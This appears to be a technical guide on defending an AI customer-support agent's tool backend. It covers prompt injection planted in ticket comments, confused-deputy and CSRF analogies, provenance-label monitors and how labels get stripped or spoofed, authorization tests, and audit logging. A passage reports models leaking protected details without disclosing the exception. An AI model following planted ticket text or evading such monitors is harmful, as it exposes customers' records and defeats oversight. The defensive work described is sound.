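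None of these calls is broken object-level authorization. To refuse them, the ownership check would have to stop Carla from reading tickets or Ana from closing her own. The check still limits the damage, because text planted in a ticket can't make Ana's agent do anything Ana couldn't do herself. Carla's agent is riskier because Carla is allowed to do more.

### The same problem in browsers

The closer web precedent is cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Suppose Ana is logged in to the desk's website and opens a malicious page in another tab. The page contains a hidden form that sends the desk a request to close ticket 48210, and a script submits it. Her browser attaches her session cookie as usual. The server finds a valid session and a ticket that Ana owns, so it closes the ticket.

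MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* lists three conditions for the attack: the request changes something, the site identifies the user only by cookies, and an attacker can predict every other value in the request. An agent that automatically adds Ana's identity to each `close_ticket` call meets much the same conditions. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler, because the browser acts both for its user and for the pages it displays, and its requests don't show which was responsible. *ACLs don't* cites CSRF as a case where access lists fail because more than two parties are involved. That argument applies well to Carla, Ben and the desk, though it had little force when Ana was asking for her own ticket.

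The usual remedy is a token, a secret value in each of the site's own forms. A correct token is good evidence that the request came from a page the desk served to Ana.

The token is weaker evidence that Ana meant to send the request. In clickjacking, an attacker loads the genuine page invisibly on top of something harmless, such as a game, so that a click on the game lands on the real "Close" button. PortSwigger's *Clickjacking (UI redressing)* explains that the token doesn't help because the genuine page sends the request and includes the token. Sites need another defense, such as telling browsers not to display their pages inside other sites. A token issued to the desk's agent would show only that the call came from the agent, which is true of all three calls above.

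A newer defense, the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, is a better precedent for agents. Browsers add it to requests, and it shows the server whether a request came from the same site or a different one. All major browsers have supported it since 2023, and Filippo Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025) recommends it over tokens, which developers have to add to every form. The header works because the browser keeps track of which page made each request. A language model has no such record of whether Ana's message or Ben's comment supplied a ticket number, so the surrounding software has to keep one.

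Tracking origins is one of three main remedies, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Wrong call | Limit the task to its starting records | Ask for confirmation | Track where arguments came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's text leads Carla's agent to Ana's ticket | Blocked | Caught if Carla reads the prompt | Blocked if the labels are right |
| The agent closes the wrong printer ticket | Missed if the task includes both tickets | Caught if the prompt describes the ticket | Missed, because both numbers came from the server |
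| Ana's address goes into a comment that Ben can read | Missed if the task includes both tickets | Caught if the prompt shows the text and its readers | Blocked if the system recognizes the address |

### Limiting a task to the records it began with

When Carla clicks "Summarize" on ticket 48211, the application already knows which ticket she means. It can store that before the model reads anything:

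```python
task = Task(caller=carla, tickets={48211})

def get_ticket(task, ticket_id):
    if ticket_id not in task.tickets:
        raise OutsideTask()
    return load_ticket(task.caller, ticket_id)   # includes the ownership check
```

Ben's text can still cause the model to request 48210, but the handler rejects the request. This works only if the model cannot add tickets to the set. Handles that carry permission can impose the same limit if the application issues them only for the starting records.

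How much the limit hinders the agent depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task "data independent" if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Summarizing one ticket and sending the summary to Carla is such a task, so the limit doesn't hinder it. Other tasks depend on what the agent reads. If Ben truthfully writes that his problem is the same as in an older ticket, a useful agent would open that ticket, which the limit prevents. The application could show Carla a button to add the older ticket, but that would interrupt her. A lot of support work depends on what the agent reads, because staff learn what to look up from customers' messages.

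### Confirmations that a person can check

A confirmation is the only one of the three remedies likely to catch the mix-up between Ana's printer tickets, but the wording has to make the mistake visible:

```
Poor:    Run close_ticket(48195)?
Better:  Close "Printer won't connect", opened November 12?
         Your other printer ticket, "Blank pages", will stay open.
```

Ana probably doesn't remember her ticket numbers, so she can't tell from the first prompt whether the ticket is the right one. The server should build the better prompt from the stored ticket, because a description written by the model could match the ticket Ana meant while the call contained the other ticket's number. For a comment, the prompt should show the full text and who will be able to read it.

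The approval must also apply only to the call that Ana saw. Dong and colleagues' monitor computes a SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint of the complete call, and ties the approval to it. If any argument changes afterwards, the digest no longer matches and the approval is void.

Atlassian advises its customers to require clear, easily understood approvals before an agent changes any data, but people who see many prompts stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many approvals agents would need across all the tasks they completed in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers can plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. Tracking the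 origin of data, and asking only when a call broke a policy, reduced this to 32.4. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, needed 18.8. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve each call in a successful run, so the figures measure how often agents would interrupt people, not how carefully people would read the prompts.

An agent can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each call. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user vouches once for an email that lists ten tasks, and the agent can then complete all ten without asking again. This is convenient when the email is harmless, but if Carla vouched for Ben's ticket without noticing the planted text, every call it led to would count as trusted.

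These savings apply to attacks, not to honest mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that origin tracking can't replace human approval when the worry is that the model has misunderstood. An "Undo" button may be better than a prompt for an action as easy to reverse as closing a ticket. Ana would see "Closed: Printer won't connect" and could reopen the ticket with one click. A refund or a message to another customer warrants a prompt because Ana can't reliably take it back.

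### Tracking where each argument came from

FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Each field in a tool's result can have its own labels. This suits a support ticket, where the server writes the ticket's number and customers write the comments. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who could read all of the pieces may read it.

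Labels alone would soon make the agent useless, because everything the model wrote after reading one of Ben's comments would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. For Carla's summary, it would go like this:

1. Carla asks for a summary of ticket 48211, and the planning model calls `get_ticket(48211)`. The number came from Carla, so it is trusted.
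2. FIDES stores Ben's comments in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable. The summary goes into another variable with the same untrusted label.
4. The application shows Carla the summary.

Ben's planted text reaches only the model without tools, so it can't cause a call to `get_ticket(48210)`, but it can still make the summary misleading. For tasks that depend on the comments, the planning model can read them. If it does, its later calls are untrusted, and FIDES blocks any that the desk has classed as consequential. The desk would have to class reads as consequential for Carla's agent. If it classed only actions that change or send data that way, as is usual, the agent could still open Ana's ticket.

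The confidentiality labels deal with Ana's address:

```
ticket 48210 may be read by           Ana, staff
ticket 48211 may be read by           Ana, Ben, staff
text based on both may be read by     Ana, staff
the comment will be visible to        Ana, Ben, staff    -> blocked
```

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded when the researchers turned the policy checks off, so hiding text in variables is not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent indirect leaks, in which an outsider learns something from which tools the agent calls.

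*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what each argument does. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, gives every argument a role, such as "target", "content" or "selector" (an argument that picks out an object), and each role requires a minimum level of trust in the origin of the argument's value. The origins, from most to least trusted, are fixed values from the application, the user's own words, tool output and outside content.

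This scheme is hard to apply to ticket numbers. If `close_ticket` accepted only numbers that Ana had typed, she couldn't ask the agent to close "the printer ticket", because the agent would get the number from `list_tickets`. The desk would have to accept numbers from the server's own ID field but reject those in comments. That rule would still allow the agent to close either of Ana's two printer tickets.

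Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. With GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the results were:

| Defense | Attacks stopped (of 27) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 58 |
| CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted data | 27 | 30 |
| PACT | 27 | 45 |

PACT stopped three more attacks than the undefended agent, which stopped 24, but it completed 13 fewer ordinary tasks. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an attack would expose a customer's records, but not if it would only close a ticket. The undefended agent's result is not reassuring, because the test used fixed attacks and real attackers adapt. FIDES also stopped only 24 attacks in this test, although Costa and colleagues reported that it stopped every attack. The two teams may have used different policies, which would mean that much of the protection depends on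 the setup.

### The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight*

Dong and colleagues built a simpler monitor for details that an agent may read but not send on. It runs after the model writes a call and before the tool acts. The application, not the model, supplies everything the monitor relies on: where each tool sends data, which arguments the tool accepts, the purpose of the current task, and the source and permitted uses of each protected detail.

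The monitor rejects unknown tools and arguments, then searches every value in the call for exact copies of protected details, marker values planted to reveal leaks, and the results of conversions the developers have registered. For each match, it checks whether that detail may go to that destination, in that argument, for that purpose. For example, if a registered rule converts an income of $175,000 to the customer tier "premium", the monitor can block "premium" in a marketing call even though the income doesn't appear. It can also remove or convert a value or ask for confirmation, but the main version only blocks.

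The researchers tried it on calls built from 12 of their synthetic customer sessions:

| Test | Prohibited calls blocked | Authorized calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that copied the customer's profile | 12 of 12 | None in this test |
| Calls that included an occupation, permitted in some cases | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

No prohibited value reached the receiver. This confirms that the matching and blocking code works, but not how well it would protect a real agent, because the researchers replayed prepared calls into a harmless local receiver and the monitor had complete information about where every detail came from. The monitor also can't recognize a paraphrase. At the support desk, it would block a comment containing Ana's address as stored, but probably not "she lives next to the station".

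Even so, inspecting the arguments is better than looking for warning signs in the model's surrounding text. In the main experiment, two DeepSeek models leaked protected details in 26 sessions without once mentioning that they were making an exception to the rule.

### Keeping the labels correct

All of these systems depend on accurate records of where data came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gets them by adding fields to each tool's schema where the model reports the source of every argument. These fields are easy to add to an existing agent, but a model that has followed Ben's text may also report the source wrongly. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the code around the model should write the records instead. In a study they cite, a simple origin check trusted statements about origin inside the tools' output, so one planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying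 each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

PACT determines origins automatically by matching text, applying rules and, in unclear cases, using a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time. It assumes the less trusted origin when the origin is uncertain, so some errors only block legitimate calls, but trusting a tool's output too much can let an attack through.

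Labels can also disappear while the agent works. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested a system that checks labels when an agent passes data by reference. Once the agent had read the full text, it could copy the words into an ordinary argument without the label. Summaries can lose labels too, so *SPA* (2026) gives each summary the label of its source. A summary of an untrusted email therefore remains untrusted. But in a long conversation, one comment from Ben can make the summary of a whole day's work untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately.

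A small support desk can get part of the benefit with one label per conversation. When the agent opens one of Ana's private tickets, the server labels the conversation private. After that, any comment that another customer could read needs Ana's approval, whatever it contains. This would sometimes interrupt her for no reason, but it also covers comments that paraphrase private text, and the model can't remove the label.

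## Testing and monitoring an agent backend for missing checks

A support desk can design its ownership checks well and still forget to apply them to one tool. To find the gap, someone has to log in as Ana, ask for Ben's ticket and see whether the server returns it.

### The two-account test

1. Create two ordinary customer accounts on a test copy of the desk. Give each account a ticket, a comment, an attachment and a stored chat, and put a different marker phrase in every record.
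2. List every tool on the running server that accepts a record ID.
3. Call each tool without the model, logged in as each account in turn. Use an ID from the caller's own records, one from the other account's, and one that the server never issued.
4. Search each reply for the other account's marker phrases. Then log in as the owner and check whether the record has changed.
5. Try the same foreign ID on every related tool, even if the first tool refuses it.
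6. Run the whole set again whenever the code changes.

OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* also recommends testing with at least two users who own different objects, so the tester doesn't have to guess which IDs to try.

Suppose nine of the desk's tools accept a record ID: `get_ticket`, `close_ticket`, `reopen_ticket`, `merge_tickets`, `export_ticket`, `get_comment`, `add_comment`, `read_attachment` and `recall_chat`. Then:

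9 tools × 2 accounts × 3 kinds of ID = 54 tests

| ID in the call | Tests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own | 18 | The tool works |
| The other account's | 18 | The server refuses, and the record stays the same |
| Never issued | 18 | The server refuses with the same message |

The desk needs the first 18 because a server that refused every call would pass the other 36. With pytest, a common testing tool for Python, one function covers all 54:

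```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("kind", ["own", "foreign", "missing"])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller", [ana, ben])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("tool", NINE_TOOLS)
def test_record_access(tool, caller, kind):
    restore_records()
    reply = call_tool(tool, caller.token, pick_id(tool, caller, kind))
    if kind == "own":
        assert reply.ok
    else:
        assert reply.refused
        assert not contains_markers(reply, other_account(caller))
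        assert records_unchanged()
```

`call_tool` should send a request to the running server with the account's real login token. A test that calls the Python function directly and supplies account 17 itself would skip the code that identifies the caller.

Both accounts should also use the same running server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* reports that MCP servers commonly authorize once and then reuse that access for later calls. If the desk's server did this, Ana might be able to open Ben's ticket only after Ben had connected, and restarting the server before each test would hide the flaw.

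### Telling a leak from a refusal

A success code doesn't prove a leak, since some APIs send one with a generic refusal. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source scanner of the same name that reports a leak only if the reply contains an object with the requested ID. The scanner can miss a leak if the server returns the record without the ID. Agent tools often return plain text for a model to read, so marker phrases work better for the desk.

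Barach tried AuthProbe on an invented recruitment API with the same flaw as McHire. The API had two accounts with three records each, and AuthProbe found all six possible reads of one account's records by the other. It reported nothing on a corrected version. Barach built both versions of the API, and AuthProbe tests only reads, so the result shows that the method works but not how many flaws it would find in real products.

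AuthProbe also determines who owns each record from the API's list call. If `list_tickets` wrongly returned Ben's ticket to Ana, AuthProbe would count the ticket as Ana's and never test it. A tester who creates the records knows who owns them and avoids this problem.

For tools that change records, the tester should trust the record over the reply. Yang and colleagues did this when they confirmed the token flaw in the business-intelligence platform, using two accounts with the lowest default role:

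| Account | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Replace the victim's token with a new one | 404 |
| Attacker | Delete the attacker's own token | 200 |
| Attacker | Delete the victim's token | 200 |
| Victim | Log in with the token | 401 |

A tester who stopped after the first row would have concluded that the platform protects other people's tokens. The last row confirms that the deletion happened.

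The tester should also check that the server gives the same refusal for an ID that belongs to someone else and an ID that doesn't exist. These tests are needed even if the server passes its protocol's official tests. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) examined an MCP extension that lets a client start a task and collect the result later. The extension's published text doesn't require servers to check who is asking for a task. MCP's conformance tests list this check as a requirement but exclude it as untestable. A server could therefore pass those tests and still give a task's result to anyone who has its ID.

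### Related tools and less obvious cases

Grackle shows why testers need to try another workspace's ID on every related tool. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026) reported that two tools for searching and reading stored knowledge accepted any `workspaceId`, so an agent could read another workspace's data. The July 2026 advisory described the same kind of gap in tools that changed tasks and sessions. A team that tested only the two knowledge tools after fixing them would have missed the gap in the task and session tools.

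The tester's list should include handlers that the developers didn't write. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) describes an experimental feature in MCP's Python toolkit that installed its own handlers for tasks. These handlers didn't check which session had created a task, so any connected client could read or cancel another client's tasks. The flaw didn't show when only one client was connected.

List tools need their own tests because they can supply the IDs that other tools accept. In AgenticMail, an agent could list any other agent's pending tasks by giving that agent's name. GitLab explains that it could then use the task IDs in the reply to claim, complete or fail those tasks. At the desk, the tester should check that `list_tickets` and `search_tickets` return only Ana's records to Ana, then try any unexpected ID they return on the other tools.

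Some calls contain more than one ID. The basic 54 tests might call `get_comment` with a ticket ID and a comment ID that both belong to another account, and a backend that checks only the ticket would refuse that call. Combining Ana's ticket with Ben's comment tests whether the backend also checks the comment. Similarly, `merge_tickets` needs a test with one ticket from each account. The tester should also call every tool without logging in, which would have exposed the flaw in the order chatbot that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe.

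Shared tickets need a list of expected answers, because "foreign" no longer always means "refuse". OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* suggests an authorization matrix, a spreadsheet of features and roles to which a team can add the data involved. For ticket 48211, the relevant rows might be:

| State of ticket 48211 | Ana calls `get_ticket` | Ana calls `close_ticket` |
|---|---|---|
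| Ben has not shared it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben shares it for reading | Allow | Refuse |
| Ben stops sharing it | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row has to follow the second on the same running server, or the test won't detect permissions that the server has stored and failed to update.

### Why tests through the chat come second

If a tester asks the agent to close Ben's ticket and the model declines, `close_ticket` may never have run, so the test can pass even if the tool has no ownership check. In the storefront experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 refused every request to cancel a stranger's order, although the unguarded tool would have cancelled it.

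Repeating the request doesn't help much. Suppose the agent leaks a record with probability *p* each time, and the tester sees no leaks in 100 independent trials. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

An agent that leaks 3% of the time would still pass this test about one time in 20, and one that leaks 1% of the time would pass more than a third of the time. A customer who made 100 attempts against the second agent would have a 63% chance of getting at least one record. After zero failures in *n* trials, the leak rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

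Even that limit applies only to the requests the tester tried. Sending one sentence a hundred times tests how the model responds to that sentence, but an attacker can send a different one. The desk would also have to repeat the trials after changing the model or the prompt. A handler's ownership check, by contrast, is ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same caller, record and permissions, so one direct test is enough for each case.

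Unlike the direct tests, chat tests can show whether Ana's identity reaches the tools through the real application and whether the agent makes wrong calls that an ownership check allows. The tester should read the tool log as well as the reply, and separately count the trials in which the model never made the call.

### What automated code review finds

The two-account test covers only the tools on the tester's list. Automated code review starts from the source code, so it can find handlers missing from that list.

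ABSENTIA, the tool that Duarte and colleagues built, uses language-model agents in two stages. The first agents work out how the application declares its routes and map them. Another agent then lists the properties each route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each property, and tries to describe a request that would violate that property. For the invoice page, one property is that only the account that owns an invoice can read it.

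The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications. They also ran it on the repaired code, since a tool that still reports a flaw after the fix hasn't correctly identified it.

| Tool | Flaws found (of 30) | Found, and no longer reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Agent told to audit the whole application | 3 | 3 |
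| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |

The unstructured agent used the same language model as ABSENTIA. It was allowed up to 200 steps per run but averaged 59, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the audit as finished. Splitting the work by route raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. Asking for a request that breaks each property uncovered only one more flaw, but it reduced the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

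A person still has to read those 77 reports, and only about half are right. A stronger model confirmed 51% of the ones it checked. A security researcher on the team examined a smaller sample without seeing the model's verdicts and confirmed 42%.

Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were in routes that weren't on the map. In the other eight cases, an agent read the vulnerable route but didn't report the flaw. Results also vary between runs. In tests of eight smaller applications, with five runs on each, a run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% turned up in all five. The median cost of a run is $44.

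*Suspected Until Inspected* describes FLINT, a tool in which a model lists, for each handler, the records a request can select, what the handler does to them, and any lines that appear to check permission. FLINT accepts the list of records as given, since an extra entry can only cause a false alarm. It accepts a permission check only after ordinary analysis code has verified it, so the model can't decide on its own that a record is safe.

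FLINT traces where each value in a permission check comes from: the caller's login, the request, a stored record or a constant. For the token flaw, the model cited the permission check as a defense, but FLINT rejected it because none of the values in the check came from the stored token. The model can respond to an objection by pointing to other code, which FLINT must also verify.

Yang and colleagues found 112 new flaws in 44 of the 57 applications they searched, and confirmed each one with a working attack between two accounts. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. A reviewer who only looks for handlers without a permission check would therefore miss many of the flaws.

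The researchers also compared FLINT with other reviewers on 69 handlers, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. All four used the same language model, and the percentages are averages across code repositories:

| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions reported | Repaired versions wrongly reported | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given FLINT's extract of the code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
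| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

Codex CLI and Claude Code, both general coding agents, did better than FLINT here. FLINT did better on 41 handlers with flaws the researchers had found themselves. It identified the right cause in 28, compared with 23 for Codex CLI and 21 for Claude Code. This second comparison probably favors FLINT, because its developers improved it while running it on these test sets.

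The coding agents' results look very different from the 3 out of 30 in ABSENTIA's test. The models and flaws differed, but these agents also received one handler at a time and could read the rest of the code. Together with ABSENTIA's jump from 3 to 18, this suggests that agents do much better when told where to look. A desk with nine tools can easily ask a coding agent about each handler separately.

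FLINT's main blind spot is any database access that the model leaves off its list, which FLINT never examines. It also produces too many reports to read in full. On five whole applications, it reported a definite flaw in 49% of 786 handlers. The researchers read the 24 reports in its most confident category and judged 8 real or plausible, 7 minor and 9 wrong.

Both teams tested web applications, so their results may not apply to agent backends. FLINT also treats the caller identified in the code as the authenticated user, which is wrong if a backend receives only the agent's service credential. Any report from these tools is best treated as a suggestion for what to test next with two accounts.

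### What to log for each call

Tests can't cover every combination of records and permissions, so the desk also needs a log that would reveal a leak in use. One entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "event": "record_access",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:32:07Z",
  "conversation": "c-7714",
  "user_id": 17,
  "credential": "desk-agent",
  "tool": "get_ticket",
  "record": "ticket:48211",
  "record_owner": 42,
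  "decision": "allowed",
  "grant_id": "share-903"
}
```

The user and the credential need separate fields, because `desk-agent` alone wouldn't show which customer was asking. Similarly, according to the *Audit log field reference* for the search engine OpenSearch, its audit log records the user who initiated a request whenever that differs from the user the request ran as.

The `grant_id` field records why Ana could read a ticket that isn't hers. Similarly, an example in *Sample Audit Log Messages*, from the data-streaming product Redpanda, includes the user, the resource, the decision and the policy that allowed the operation. When Carla reads a customer's ticket, the log entry should record which case she had open.

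OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* provides fixed event names to make alerts easier to write. Some products have a standard event for refusals, such as `AUTHZ_fail` in Canonical's *Security Logging*. The desk has to log successful calls too, because an attacker's call succeeds when the ownership check is missing.

A developer who forgets the ownership check in a handler may forget the log entry too, so shared code that wraps every tool call should write the log. That code should take the owner from the stored record and, for a list or search, add an entry for every record returned. It should leave out the ticket's text so that the log doesn't become another place where Ben's data can leak.

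### Warning signs

Requests for consecutive IDs are the easiest pattern to recognize. If Ana's account requests tickets 48211, 48212 and 48213 within a minute, someone is probably trying numbers in order. An alert for this pattern should count successful requests as well as refused ones. If the desk uses random IDs, it can count how many different records each account requests.

Repeated refusals mean the ownership check is working, but they are still worth investigating. CISA recommends establishing a baseline of normal activity first, and agents need a separate baseline because models miscopy numbers and retry failed calls. Many refusals in one conversation suggest a persistent customer or a model error. If agents working for ten customers all request ticket 48210 on the same afternoon, the number probably comes from text they all read, such as a help article.

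The most serious sign is a successful call where the user and the owner differ and the log contains no grant:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tool_log
WHERE decision = 'allowed'
  AND record_owner <> user_id
  AND grant_id IS NULL;
```

This query should return nothing, so a single row justifies an alert. It skips records without an owner, such as guest orders, because SQL doesn't count a comparison with NULL as true. Those records need a second query that looks for access without a recorded verification. A faulty permission check could also log a grant that doesn't exist, so a separate job should compare the logged grants with the desk's sharing history.

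Monitoring is much harder without the owner field. Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026), in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, built a monitor to infer from an application's traffic who may access what. It can't treat every successful request as permitted, because the application may have the flaw the monitor is meant to detect. On 64,400 synthetic requests, the monitor caught every attack but also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate requests. At that rate, a desk with 10,000 legitimate calls a day would get more than 3,300 false alarms daily. The desk's own server can look up the owner and avoid most of this inference.

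If the query returns a row, the desk should switch off the tool involved and run the foreign-ID tests on all nine tools, since another may be missing the same check. The desk can then use the log to find which other records callers reached through those tools and which customers it has to tell.
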